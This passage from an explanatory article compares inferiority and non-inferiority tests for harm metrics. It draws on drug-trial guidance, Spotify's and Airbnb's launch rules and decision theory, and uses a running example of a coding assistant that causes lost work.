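They did include crashes among the costs, at $437,839 a year, but this figure covers only property damage. Their analysis plan had listed possible injuries as a cost, but they multiplied the damage from the ten definite crashes, none of which had hurt anyone, by 181 to cover the state. If they had scaled up the two possible injury crashes in the same way, they would have had about 360 a year to put a price on. Two cases are weak evidence for that estimate, but ten crashes without an injury are also weak evidence for an estimate of zero.

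If injuries were given a modest monetary value, the rule's benefits might still have outweighed its harm. A legislature can reasonably accept some harm for a large enough benefit. By 1981 the general rule allowing right turns on red applied throughout the continental United States outside New York City. But the Virginia data could not support the claim that the rule posed no significant hazard. The commissioner could have recommended it for its savings while saying that the crash study was too small to rule out a serious rise in injuries and had almost no data on pedestrians.

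## How does a non-inferiority test ask for evidence of safety, and how is its margin set?

A non-inferiority test would have required Virginia's researchers to show that any rise in crashes was smaller than a limit they had chosen in advance. Their interval for injury crashes reached +96%, so the study would have failed with any limit below that.

The test comes from drug research. When a placebo would be unethical, researchers compare a new drug with an established one and try to show that the new drug is not much worse. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains this use in detail but makes no recommendations about testing safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also covers "non-inferior safety", which means showing that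 a treatment does not increase the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. This is close to what a company wants to know about a guardrail metric.

### The two tests side by side

Let h be the true rise in the rate of harm and M the non-inferiority margin, the largest rise the company will accept.

| | Inferiority test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | h ≤ 0 (no harm) | h ≥ M (harm at least as large as the margin) |
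| Alternative hypothesis | h > 0 | h < M |
| A significant result means | the change does harm | any harm is smaller than M |
| A false positive is | an alarm about a harmless change | a pass for a change with harm of M or more |
| Usual result if the test is tiny | no alarm | no pass |

Schultzberg and colleagues point out that when a change has no effect on a metric, the null hypothesis of the inferiority test is true, but so is the alternative hypothesis of the non-inferiority test. A team with a harmless change therefore has a strong reason to collect more data if it runs a non-inferiority test, and no reason to if it runs an inferiority test.

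### The procedure, with numbers

The company fixes the margin M before the test begins. When the test ends, it calculates a one-sided upper confidence bound on the harm, which at the 5% significance level is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. The change passes only if this bound is below M. A change whose true harm equals M passes in about 5% of tests, and a more harmful one passes less often.

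Suppose the coding-assistant company sets M at 0.10 percentage points. It would accept a rise in the rate of lost work from 0.20% to just under 0.30%, or up to 1,000 more people per million users in two weeks. With 20 losses in the control group and 28 in the treatment group, the upper bound is

0.08 + 1.645 × 0.069 ≈ 0.19 points

This is above 0.10, so the change fails, although the inferiority test raised no flag on the same data.

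Failing the test does not show that the change is harmful. With 10,000 users in each group, even a harmless change would pass only about 48% of the time. If both groups had recorded 20 losses, the upper bound would have been 0.104 points and the change would still have failed, because the group with the change needed 19 losses or fewer to pass.

For an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the company needs this many users in each group:

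n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / M² ≈ 24,700

where p is the base rate of 0.20%. If the change truly raises the rate by 0.05 points, which the company has said it would accept, the number grows to about 111,000, because the true harm is now much closer to the margin. Drug regulators usually apply a stricter level of 2.5%. The upper bound in the example would then be 0.22 points, and the company would need about 31,300 users per group for a harmless change.

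The next table gives the chance that each test lets the change through.

| True rise in lost work | Inferiority test, 10,000 per group | Non-inferiority test, 10,000 per group | Inferiority test, 24,700 per group | Non-inferiority test, 24,700 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 48% | 95% | 80% |
| 0.05 points | 82% | 18% | 68% | 32% |
| 0.10 points | 59% | 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 0.20 points | 17% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

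Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?* says that non-inferiority tests need more statistical power, but it compares a test that can detect a large regression with one that can confirm a tight margin. When both tests use 0.10 points, the inferiority test needs slightly more data, about 30,800 users per group to detect a rise of that size with 80% power. The non-inferiority test seems to need more data mainly because a change can pass an inferiority test with hardly any.

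### Four pictures of an interval

The inferiority test compares the lower confidence bound with zero, and the non-inferiority test compares the upper bound with the margin. The two bounds form a 90% confidence interval, which can lie in four positions relative to zero and the margin. The outcomes below are for the coding assistant with a margin of 0.10 points.

| Users per group | Losses (control, treatment) | 90% interval, in points | Significant harm? | Within the margin? |
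|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 80, 80 | −0.05 to +0.05 | no | yes |
| 200,000 | 400, 480 | +0.02 to +0.06 | yes | yes |
| 10,000 | 20, 28 | −0.03 to +0.19 | no | no |
| 40,000 | 80, 112 | +0.02 to +0.14 | yes | no |

With 80 losses in each group, the company has positive evidence that any harm is acceptably small. A rise of 0.04 points would still fit the data, so the company has not shown that the two versions are equally safe.

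With 20 and 28 losses, the result is inconclusive. An inferiority test alone would find no significant harm here, just as it would with 80 and 80 losses. Spotify's *Lesson 6*, part of a course on reading test results, labels such a metric "possibly inferior" and advises users to check the harmful end of the interval to see how bad the effect could be. Without a margin, Spotify's software would label the same metric "has not deteriorated".

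With 80 and 112 losses, the change does harm, but the harm may or may not exceed the margin. If the whole interval lay above 0.10, the data would show that the harm exceeds the margin.

The case of 400 and 480 losses confuses people because the change makes users lose more work, but the increase is smaller than the company said it would accept. The FDA's diagrams include this kind of case, and the agency describes the new drug as actually inferior to the old one even though it meets the non-inferiority standard.

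Spotify's pages give conflicting advice on what to do when a test shows that a metric got worse, but by less than the margin. In *What is a Non-inferiority Test?*, a page takes 20 milliseconds longer to load, with an interval of 5 to 35 milliseconds and a margin of 50, and the team can ship. *Lesson 1* describes a metric in the same position but concludes that the feature is not safe to launch, because Spotify's software also checks every guardrail for deterioration. This stricter rule brings back the problem that Hoenig and Heisey described, since a large enough test would block a launch over a harm the company had already agreed to accept. It would be better to report the measured harm and have someone decide whether the benefit is worth it.

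### Where the number comes from

Someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable, because no statistical method can. *Lesson 1* suggests asking what negative change would be acceptable, and what change would be so small that the two versions are practically equal. The answers can be very different. A company might accept 1,000 more people per million losing work in exchange for a much faster assistant, but it could hardly call the two versions equal. For safety comparisons, the European Medicines Agency wants a clinical justification for the margin, such as an acceptable increase in risk. The FDA's 2008 rule for diabetes drugs gave a number for the acceptable increase in heart disease risk.

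The FDA sets the margin for a drug's benefits in two steps. Its example is a trial that compared reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, with an older drug, streptokinase. Earlier placebo-controlled trials had found that streptokinase lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. That limit is the first margin, M1. If mortality on reteplase were more than 2.1 points higher than on streptokinase, reteplase might be no better than a placebo. The second margin, M2, is the largest loss of benefit judged acceptable, which in this case was half of M1, or 1.05 points. The trial ruled out an increase of that size, and the FDA approved the drug.

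A software company can use the first step when it replaces one safeguard with another. Suppose the coding assistant's permission prompts prevent 0.08 points of lost work compared with having no safeguard, and the company wants to replace them with a filter that blocks dangerous commands. With a margin of 0.10 points and enough users, a filter that blocked nothing would pass, so the margin has to be smaller than the protection the old safeguard gives.

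The second step attracts more criticism. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, objected to it in comments on an earlier draft of the FDA's guidance. It called the choice of M2 subjective and often poorly understood, and proposed requiring only M1. M2 is subjective, but without it a drug could lose nearly all of the older drug's benefit and still pass. For most guardrail metrics there is no equivalent of M1 to fall back on, so the company has to make the judgment.

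Guidance differs on whether a large expected benefit justifies a wider margin. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Margin?* defines the margin as the deterioration a team will accept in exchange for a gain on its success metric. The FDA allows a larger M2 if the new drug is shown to have an important advantage. The European Medicines Agency does not let researchers widen the margin for advantages they assume when planning a trial; they must demonstrate the advantage and then weigh it against the loss. The European rule is safer for launch decisions too, because teams are usually optimistic about their own features, and often wrong. If running commands unasked saved no time, the company would have no reason to accept any extra lost work.

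Both regulators also warn about sloppy trials. Poor data usually hide a difference, which makes a test that looks for one fail but can make a non-inferiority test pass falsely. If the assistant raises lost work by 0.16 points among people who let it run commands, but half of the treatment group never do so during the two weeks, the average rise across the group is 0.08 points. A large enough test would pass the change, even though the people who use the feature would face a harm well above the margin.

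### Absolute and relative margins

The company could write its margin as 0.10 percentage points or as a 50% increase. These are the same at the expected base rate of 0.20%. But if the people in the test happen to be careful and only 0.05% of the control group lose work, the absolute margin allows the rate to triple, while the relative one allows a rise of only 0.025 percentage points. With 10,000 users in each group, 5 losses in the control group and 8 in the treatment group would pass the test with the absolute margin, even though 20 in each group would fail it.

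This happens in real trials. Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, examined 48 comparisons with absolute margins. They converted each margin into a relative one using the event rate the trial's researchers had expected, then applied it to the rate observed in the control group. The result changed in 11 comparisons. Ten of these had been reported as non-inferior and no longer qualified, and the published conclusions did not mention the problem for any of the ten.

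One of them was TREAT, which compared major bleeding on two anti-clotting drugs. The researchers expected a rate of 1.2% and allowed an increase of 1.0 percentage point, or 83% of the expected rate. The control group's rate was only 0.69%, so the margin would have allowed bleeding to rise to almost two and a half times that rate. An 83% increase on 0.69% is about 0.57 points, just below the upper confidence limit of 0.58. The trial therefore met its 1.0-point margin easily but would have narrowly missed a margin of 83%. The two groups had 13 and 14 cases of bleeding, so the drug being tested may well be no worse, but the test was less demanding than the researchers had intended.

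*Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (Quartagno, Walker and colleagues, 2020) describes a more cautious response in the ISAR-SAFE trial, which also had far fewer events than expected. The trial met its absolute margin, but the data were compatible with a threefold increase in risk, and the investigators did not claim non-inferiority.

Relative margins require larger samples than absolute ones. In an example from Quartagno and colleagues, with an expected risk of 5% and a largest acceptable risk of 10%, a trial needs 400 patients per group with an absolute margin and 832 with a relative one. The gap widens for rare harms. If the coding assistant's base rate were 0.05%, an absolute margin of 0.10 percentage points would require fewer than 10,000 users per group, but a relative margin of 50% would require about 150,000.

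An absolute margin has the advantage of reflecting how many people a launch would hurt. But it only makes sense near the base rate the company had in mind, and a test population often differs from the people who get the product later. Greco and colleagues suggest that using both an absolute and a relative margin may be safest. For the coding assistant, this would mean requiring any rise to be below both 0.10 points and 50%.

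### Margins chosen for the wrong reasons

In the running example, a team could announce a margin of 0.20 points after seeing the upper bound of 0.19, and the change would pass. If the team always chose its margin this way, every change would pass. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting margins after the fact, because it is hard to prove that the results did not influence the choice. The team can still truthfully report that its data are hard to reconcile with a rise above 0.19 points, as long as it doesn't present that number as a limit set in advance.

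Researchers sometimes have a good reason to change the margin after seeing data. The OVIVA trial compared oral with intravenous antibiotics for bone and joint infections. Its investigators expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients and set a margin of 5 percentage points. When the failure rate across both groups turned out to be 12.5%, they decided that a margin of 7.5 points was reasonable. Quartagno and colleagues think the new margin was clinically sensible, but they warn that using the data to choose the margin raises the chance of declaring an inferior treatment non-inferior. They propose that researchers specify in advance a margin for each possible control-group rate, and use a slightly stricter significance level if they change the margin. A company could include these rules in its launch plan in a few lines.

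More often, companies are tempted to choose a margin that fits the number of users they have. In the example, the company could get 80% power for a harmless change with its 10,000 users per group if it widened the margin to about 0.16 points. With 1,000 users per group, the margin would have to be 0.50 points, which would allow the rate of lost work to rise to three and a half times its current level. The company would be accepting more harm because it had collected less data, which is the same fault the inferiority test has.

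*What is a Non-inferiority Margin?* comes close to recommending this by saying that the margin must be large enough for the available sample. It adds that the margin must also reflect a genuine tolerance for harm, but does not say what to do when the two conflict. The FDA admits that feasibility influences its own choices. It rarely requires large cardiovascular trials to rule out a loss smaller than half of the older drug's effect, because the trials would become too big. For trials of a drug's benefits, the European Medicines Agency rejects an "arbitrary achievable margin" and says researchers should acknowledge that they cannot meet the standard. This is the better rule for harms as well. A company can use the number of available users to decide whether a test is worth running, but not to decide how much lost work is acceptable.

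A margin can also be so wide that it rules out almost no harm. With a margin of 1 percentage point and 10,000 users per group, a change that made lost work five times as common would pass more than half the time. Spotify warns that such margins give false confidence, and that very tight ones block so many changes that teams are tempted to remove the guardrail. It recommends that teams start with inferiority tests and move to margins after tracking their guardrails in at least a dozen experiments. This is reasonable for page loading times, but for lost work it could mean a dozen launches with little evidence about the harm.

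### Does a margin license harm?

A margin of 0.10 points seems to permit a team to destroy some of its users' work. Many small accepted harms can also add up to a large one. *Non-inferiority testing*, a tutorial for product analysts, warns of these "cascading losses", and medical researchers call a similar process "biocreep". If the coding-assistant company launched ten changes that each raised the rate of lost work by 0.05 points, the rate would go from 0.20% to 0.70%, even though each change was within the margin of the version before it.

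But a company without a margin also launches harmful changes. With 10,000 users per group, a change that causes a 0.10-point rise passes the inferiority test 59% of the time and the non-inferiority test 5% of the time. The inferiority test therefore allows more harm, and nobody has agreed to it. Under either test, harm can add up over successive launches. The company can limit this by comparing new versions with a fixed earlier version, or by setting a yearly limit on the total harm from all launches. It can also decide not to launch a change that passes. The European Medicines Agency states that a successful non-inferiority result does not automatically lead to a favourable decision on a drug's benefits and risks.

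The objection is stronger for catastrophes. If the assistant could erase a hospital's patient records, a margin of one case per million users would sound appalling in a launch plan, and a margin of zero would be unworkable. Most tests are too small to rule out even one case per million. If none of 10,000 users suffers such a loss, the 95% upper bound on the rate is still about 300 per million. Ruling out one per million would take about three million users without a case.

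Widening the margin until the test can pass would be the worst response, for the reason the European Medicines Agency gives. Running the test at all also raises an ethical problem, because it could detect the harm only by letting it happen to someone. Under international guidance quoted by the FDA, researchers should generally not give patients a placebo when an available treatment is known to prevent death or irreversible injury. By the same reasoning, the company should probably keep the permission prompt for commands that could destroy irreplaceable data, and use the 0.10-point margin only for losses that users can recover from.

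## How do companies turn many harm metrics into one launch rule?

A margin sets the acceptable harm on one metric, but most tests have several guardrail metrics. The coding-assistant company would probably watch crashes, running costs and support requests as well as lost work, so it needs a rule that combines the results into one launch decision.

The simplest rule is to run an inferiority test on each guardrail metric and launch if none of them gets significantly worse. Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* describes this as the usual starting point for teams at Spotify. A team only has to select the metric, and the company's software will not recommend a launch if that metric shows a significant decline in performance. According to Schultzberg, these guardrails do not change the number of users a test needs, because teams plan their tests to detect improvements,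 while an inferiority test checks for harm.

This makes guardrails easy to add, but it also means nobody has checked whether the test could detect the harm. Suppose the assistant's success metric is the share of users who finish a project within two weeks. Half of them do so now, and the team wants 80% power to detect a rise of five percentage points. The usual rule of thumb gives 1,600 users per group. About three people in a control group of that size would lose work. If the change doubled that rate, about six people in the treatment group would lose work, and an inferiority test would detect the increase only about one time in four, even though the team had sized the experiment correctly for the success metric.

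Schultzberg regards non-inferiority tests as statistically better and reports that almost all Spotify teams use them within a year of starting to experiment. During setup, Spotify's software checks whether the planned sample is large enough for guardrails with a margin. Other companies seem to find the change harder. In *When being "good enough" is enough*, the consultants Korem and Lancry-Dayan (2025) write that they often see firms mistake a non-significant result for evidence of non-inferiority. The direction of the test is also easy to get wrong. In their own guide, one pair of hypotheses is reversed, so a significant result would show a harm larger than the margin.

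### What the software does by default

According to their documentation, none of seven commercial platforms requires a guardrail to clear a margin by default. This gives some support to Alcain and colleagues' claim about "most" commercial platforms.

LaunchDarkly's *Regression detection* says the company's software reports a regression only if the whole confidence interval lies on the worse side of zero. The software requires a minimum number of users first, but then counts any interval that includes zero as "not detected", however wide it is. Datadog's *Progressive Rollouts and Canaries* describes a similar rule for gradual releases, which pause or stop when a guardrail gets significantly worse.

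GrowthBook offers two preset launch rules. "Clear Signals" requires every goal metric to improve and no guardrail to fail. "Do No Harm" requires only that no metric is significantly worse, so despite its name, it requires no evidence of safety. GrowthBook judges whether a test has collected enough data by the width of the intervals on the goal metrics, so the interval on a guardrail such as lost work can be any width. In GrowthBook's monitored releases, the new version goes by default to 1% of users, then in steps to 50%, and to everyone when the schedule ends. During the release, GrowthBook shows status labels that include "safe to ship".

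Optimizely's *Guardrail alerts* describes a different check, which compares the estimate itself with a threshold that the user sets. The user can also require statistical significance before the alert goes out, which reduces false alarms but makes harm harder to notice in a small test. The software can pause an experiment when a guardrail crosses the threshold, but this is off by default.

Three of the platforms let a team test against a margin, though the amount of work involved varies. Spotify's software, Confidence, runs an inferiority test on every guardrail and adds a non-inferiority test if the team enters a margin. Eppo added an optional cutoff with *Non-inferiority testing with Guardrail Cutoffs* (2024). Before that, a "guardrail" in Eppo was only a metric that the software added to every experiment. According to Eppo's *Guardrail cutoffs*, a metric with a cutoff stays yellow while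 the harmful end of its interval is past the cutoff. With the default 95% interval, this amounts to a non-inferiority test at the stricter 2.5% level.

Statsig users have to do the comparison themselves. Statsig's *One-Sided Test* explains that the software has no margin setting and by default runs a two-sided test on each metric, which is less sensitive to harm than a one-sided test at the same significance level. A company can add its own launch rule. Statsig's *Decision Framework* describes a form where the company chooses "roll out", "discuss" or "do not roll out" for each combination of results on one primary metric and the guardrails. The software recommends the chosen action but doesn't enforce it.

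### Spotify's rule

Schultzberg and colleagues set out the full rule that Spotify uses. A team should launch a change if and only if:

1. at least one success metric is significantly better;
2. every guardrail with a margin passes its non-inferiority test;
3. no metric of any kind is significantly worse;
4. no quality check fails.

The quality checks look for faults in the experiment itself, such as groups whose sizes differ more than random assignment can explain.

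The third condition covers success metrics, guardrails, and what Spotify calls deterioration metrics, which have an inferiority test but no margin. Schultzberg and colleagues apply this condition even to guardrails with margins, as some protection against teams that set their margins too wide. As a result, it can block a launch over a harm that the margin allows.

Schultzberg and colleagues' example of a music test shows a weakness of deterioration metrics. Minutes of podcast listening have a margin, but the share of users whose app crashes is only a deterioration metric. The team would therefore have to show that listening had not fallen by more than the margin, but for crashes it would only need the test not to find a significant increase. They concede this but defend deterioration metrics as a compromise, because the company can monitor important metrics in every experiment without asking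 each team to choose a margin. A team that wants the higher standard for a metric can still add a margin.

### Why more guardrails call for more power

Statisticians usually advise companies that run many significance tests to make each one stricter. Spotify does this for success metrics because its rule requires only one of them to improve significantly. If a change that has no effect is tested on five independent success metrics at the 5% level, it has a 23% chance of showing a significant improvement on at least one. Spotify therefore divides the 5% by the number of success metrics, so it tests each of the five at 1%.

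Guardrails with margins need no such correction. Suppose the coding assistant raises lost work by exactly the margin and does no other harm. It launches only if it passes every guardrail, and it passes the lost-work guardrail in at most 5% of tests. Adding nine more guardrails cannot raise its chance of launching above 5%, because each one is another test it could fail.

Those extra chances also count against harmless changes. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, its chance of passing all ten is

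0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or less than 11%. A team could plan every guardrail test to the usual standard and still withhold nine harmless changes out of ten. The problem is smaller if the guardrails tend to move together, and it would disappear if they were all copies of one metric.

Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by requiring more power from each test. Let β be the accepted probability of withholding a good change, G the number of guardrails with margins, and α₋ the total probability of a false alarm from the inferiority tests and quality checks. A good change has to avoid a false alarm and also pass all the other tests. If β′ is the probability of failing at least one of those other tests, the company needs

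(1 − α₋)(1 − β′) = 1 − β, which gives β′ = (β − α₋) / (1 − α₋)

It then divides β′ into G + 1 equal shares, one for each guardrail and one for the success metrics. In the worst case the failures never coincide and their probabilities simply add up. The probability of failure allowed for each test is therefore

β* = (β − α₋) / ((1 − α₋)(G + 1))

With ten guardrails, β at 20% and α₋ at 1%, β* is about 1.7%, so each test needs 98.3% power. For the coding assistant's lost-work guardrail, with a margin of 0.10 points, that raises the number of users needed in each group from about 24,700 to about 56,000. The formula also requires α₋ to be smaller than β, because if false alarms alone could stop more than a fifth of good changes, no number of users could guarantee a total below a fifth.

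A "false negative" in this calculation is a good change that the company withholds. Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* and Spotify's page on inferiority tests both describe the error that needs controlling as a missed regression. That would be right for an inferiority test, but the correction applies to the non-inferiority tests, where it makes good changes more likely to be released. The chance of passing a change whose harm equals the margin is at most 5% with or without the correction.

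To limit false alarms, the rule divides α₋ among all the inferiority tests and quality checks, which makes the inferiority tests less sensitive to harm. With α₋ at 5% and 14 tests in total, each has a significance level of about 0.36%. In the coding-assistant test with 10,000 users per group, the chance of detecting a doubling of lost work would fall from 83% to 46%. A company that cares about a particular harm should give it a margin instead of leaving it among the deterioration metrics.

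### The simulation

Schultzberg and colleagues tested their rule on simulated experiments with five success metrics, five guardrails with margins, two more deterioration metrics and two quality checks. They allowed a 20% chance of withholding a good change and ran each setting 100,000 times. They compared a design without corrections, one that corrected only the significance levels, and one that also corrected the power. The table gives the share of runs in which the rule launched a good change, meaning one that improved the success metrics and harmed nothing.

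| How the metrics were related | No correction | Significance levels only | Significance levels and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 26% | 32% | 86% |
| Success metrics nearly identical, guardrails independent | 21% | 27% | 84% |
| Success metrics and guardrails all nearly identical | 62% | 76% | 95% |

Only the full correction reached the intended 80%. It exceeds that target when the metrics move together, so a company with closely related guardrails would collect more data than it needs. When the change had no effect on any metric, the full design launched it in 1% to 5% of runs. Without corrections, the launch rate reached 11% in one setting.

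The full design launched the simulated harmful changes in at most 1.4% of runs, but these changes were easy to stop because they worsened all five guardrails by the full margin and improved nothing. The simulation does not include a harder case for the coding-assistant company, a change that saves time but makes one guardrail worse. In that case, the protection is the 5% limit of the single non-inferiority test. The simulated data also followed a normal distribution with a known variance, which makes them much easier to test than a few dozen cases of lost work.

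Spotify's experiments often lack adequate power on at least one metric. In *Beyond Winning*, Spotify reports that it counts a neutral experiment as informative only if all its relevant metrics had enough power. About 64% of its experiments meet this standard or another for a useful result, such as a detected regression. Most of the neutral experiments that fail the power standard had enough power on several metrics but not all. A team could raise its share of useful results by planning to detect only larger effects, but Spotify warns that this would reduce precision.

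### Airbnb's three checks

Airbnb built its system because a team can improve its own metrics at the expense of another team's. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes three checks, based on an article by Xifara, a data scientist at the company, and Andersen:

- **Impact:** the estimated worsening of the metric must stay within a threshold, t.
- **Power:** the standard error must be smaller than a set fraction of t, for example 0.8 × t.
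- **Significant negative:** for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, there must be no statistically significant worsening, however small.

A change that fails any check goes to the affected teams for discussion. The system flags about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb eventually stops about five. Some of the other 20 may have done real harm that the teams accepted in exchange for a benefit, so they weren't necessarily false alarms. The figures don't count any harmful changes that passed all the checks.

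The power check improves on an inferiority test alone, because a team can no longer pass by collecting hardly any data. It limits how imprecise the estimate can be, although InfoQ describes its purpose as making sure that the results are statistically significant. The limit is loose. With a standard error of 0.8t, the 95% interval extends about 1.6t on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of no harm would be compatible with a harm one and a half times the threshold.

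Airbnb can also raise the threshold for experiments that include a smaller share of its users, so that they finish in about the same time as the others. This makes sense if the change will only reach those users, because the total harm is then smaller. If the company plans to release the change to everyone, it is letting the sample size determine how much harm it tolerates.

### The same data under both rules

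Suppose the coding-assistant company sets both Airbnb's threshold and Spotify's margin at 0.10 percentage points and applies both rules to its original result of 20 losses against 28.

| Check | Requirement | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, impact | estimated rise no more than 0.10 points | 0.08 | pass |
| Airbnb, power | standard error below 0.08 points | 0.069 | pass |
| Airbnb, significant negative | no significant rise | p = 0.12, one-sided | pass |
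| Spotify, non-inferiority | upper bound below 0.10 points | 0.19 | fail |

Nobody would have to discuss the change under Airbnb's rule, but under Spotify's rule the company would withhold it or keep testing, even if the assistant had become much faster. If the team had entered lost work as a metric in Spotify's software without setting a margin, however, the change would have passed there too.

The rules disagree because Airbnb's impact check compares the estimate with 0.10, while the non-inferiority test compares the upper bound with 0.10. If the true harm is exactly 0.10 points, the estimate falls below 0.10 about half the time, so the impact check passes the change about half the time. The non-inferiority test passes it 5% of the time. The next table gives the chances of passing for other true harms, with 10,000 users per group.

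| True rise in lost work | Passes Airbnb's impact check | Passes the non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 48% |
| 0.05 points | 77% | 18% |
| 0.10 points | 50% | 5% |
| 0.20 points | 10% | under 1% |

Airbnb's other two checks barely affect these figures at this sample size. A change would have to raise lost work by about 0.23 points, more than doubling the rate, to have only a 5% chance of passing the impact check.

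With more users, the impact check stops more of the harms above the threshold, but a harm exactly at the threshold still passes half the time. The significance check can then catch harms that the impact check misses. With 40,000 users per group, and 80 losses in the control group and 112 in the treatment group, the estimate would still be 0.08 points and pass the impact check, but the rise would be significant. The company would have to discuss the change if it had classed lost work as a sensitive metric.

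Airbnb's approach needs only about 6,200 users per group to satisfy the power check for lost work, compared with 24,700 for a non-inferiority test that passes a harmless change 80% of the time. It also sends few harmless changes for discussion. It suits a company that wants to pick out a few dozen experiments a month for people to examine, but it is much less suitable as evidence that the unflagged experiments are safe. With 20 losses in the control group, the coding-assistant company would have to discuss the change once the treatment group reached 31 losses, only one fewer than the 32 at which a plain inferiority test would have flagged it.

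## How should the costs of the two mistakes set the launch threshold?

The 5% significance level is a convention that doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do. If the coding-assistant company withholds a harmless change, its users keep clicking "yes" unnecessarily, but if it launches a harmful one, some of them lose work. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, derives the launch threshold from the sizes of these two losses.

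### The break-even probability

Suppose there are only two possibilities: the change does no harm, or it raises the rate of lost work by 0.10 percentage points. Let p be the probability of harm after the test. B is the benefit lost by withholding a harmless change, and C is the net loss from launching a harmful one, after subtracting any time that the harmful version saves. Launching has an expected loss of pC, and withholding has an expected loss of (1 − p)B. The company should launch if

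pC < (1 − p)B, or p < B / (B + C)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If launching a harmful change is three times as bad as withholding a harmless one, it is 25%.

To find p, the company needs a prior probability of harm, which it might take from its record with earlier changes. We assume 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. The company can update this prior in two ways with its original result, 20 losses against 28.

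| Evidence used | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm | Decision at a 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label "not significant" | 1.6 to 1 for no harm | 21% | launch |
| The observed estimate, 0.08 points | 1.9 to 1 for harm | 44.5% | withhold |

A team that relied on the label would expect an average gain of 0.16B from launching (0.79B − 0.21 × 3B). If it used the counts instead, it would expect an average loss of 0.78B. With 20 losses in the control group, the company should launch if the treatment group has 23 losses or fewer. The limit is 31 under the inferiority test and 19 under the non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.10 points.

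### The cost ratio hidden in a 5% level

The same formula can also be used to find the cost ratio for which a given test is the right rule. If a test lets a change launch when the probability of harm is at most p\*, it is right for a company whose costs satisfy C / B = (1 − p\*) / p\*. The next table gives this ratio for the two 5% tests, with the same 30% prior and the same two possibilities.

| Test | C / B with 10,000 users per group | C / B with 40,000 users per group |
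|---|---|---|
| Inferiority test | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Non-inferiority test, margin 0.10 points | 9 | 3.6 |

With 10,000 users per group, a company that launches whenever the inferiority test is not significant acts as if destroying users' work were less serious than making them click "yes". Few companies would say so openly. The implied ratio between the two harms also changes with the number of users in the test, although lost work is equally serious however many people the company enrols. A fixed significance level therefore can't match a fixed view of the harms' relative seriousness across tests of different sizes.

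*Significance Test for Accident Reductions Based on Classical Statistics and Economic Consequences*, an early example from road safety, proposes using the costs of both errors to choose the significance level for before-and-after crash counts. It criticizes the common practice of fixing one error rate arbitrarily and ignoring the other.

### When larger harms cost more

Real harms come in more than two sizes. Suppose the benefit of running commands unasked would exactly offset the harm from a 0.10-point rise in lost work. If the harm grows in proportion to the rise, the decision depends only on the average of the possible rises, weighted by their probabilities, and the company should launch if that average is below 0.10 points.

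The cost may grow faster than that. A company can answer a few hundred extra complaints individually, but a few thousand may drive away customers who lost nothing themselves. A simple way to represent this is to make the cost proportional to the square of the rise, so a rise of 0.20 points costs four times as much as one of 0.10. The table shows the expected cost of launching as a multiple of the benefit. The calculation treats all effect sizes as equally plausible before the test and assigns zero cost to a fall in lost work.

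| Cost of harm | 20 and 28 losses, 10,000 per group | 80 and 112 losses, 40,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to the rise | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Grows with the square of the rise | 1.09 | 0.76 |

The estimate is 0.08 points in both columns. With proportional costs, the company should launch after either test. With squared costs, it should withhold the change after the smaller test, because rises above 0.15 points have only about a 16% probability but account for half of the expected cost. After the larger test, such rises are very unlikely.

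An inferiority test gives the opposite advice, because only the larger test shows a significant harm.

### Choosing a rule without a prior

A company with no prior it trusts can choose its launch rule by *minimax regret*, a criterion economists developed for this situation. A rule's *regret* is the probability that it leads to the wrong choice multiplied by the loss from that choice. Regret depends on the true harm, which nobody knows, so the analyst calculates each rule's regret for every possible harm and chooses the rule whose largest regret is smallest.

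The worst cases below are for the coding assistant, with proportional costs and the same break-even point of 0.10 points. One unit is one extra person per million losing work in two weeks, or a benefit of equal value.

| Rule, with 10,000 users per group | Largest regret from launching | Largest regret from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Inferiority test | 190 | 90 |
| Launch if the estimate is below 0.10 points | 130 | 110 |
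| Non-inferiority test, margin 0.10 points | 6 | 530 |

The middle rule has the smallest worst case. Economists call it the *empirical success* rule because it picks whichever option did better in the data, even if the difference is small. Airbnb's impact check works the same way, so there is a good argument for using it even though it is weak evidence of safety. If both mistakes cost the same per unit and the company must decide now, comparing the estimate with the break-even point is a sensible rule.

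The costs of the two mistakes are often unequal. *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (Tetenov, 2012) gives different weights to the regret from adopting a worse treatment and the regret from rejecting a better one. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) works out which weights would justify the usual tests, where a new treatment is adopted only after significant evidence that it is better.

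A 5% test is right if a wrong adoption costs 19 times as much as a wrong rejection, regardless of the size of either mistake. The test adopts a barely worse treatment up to 5% of the time and rejects a barely better one up to 95% of the time, so the highest expected costs of the two mistakes are equal (19 × 0.05 = 0.95). If the costs are proportional to the size of the mistake, mistakes about nearly equal treatments cost little, and the ratio has to be 102 instead of 19. For a 1% test, the ratio has to be 99 with fixed costs and 970 with proportional costs.

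A non-inferiority test with its margin at the break-even point has this form. At the 5% level, it suits a company that considers a harmful launch about 100 times as bad as an equally large missed benefit. For a company that considers it three times as bad (K = 3), Tetenov's figure is a 34% test. The coding assistant would then launch only if the estimate were about 0.07 points or lower, which is 0.41 standard errors below the 0.10-point margin. The change would pass with at most 27 losses in the treatment group, but there were 28, so it fails.

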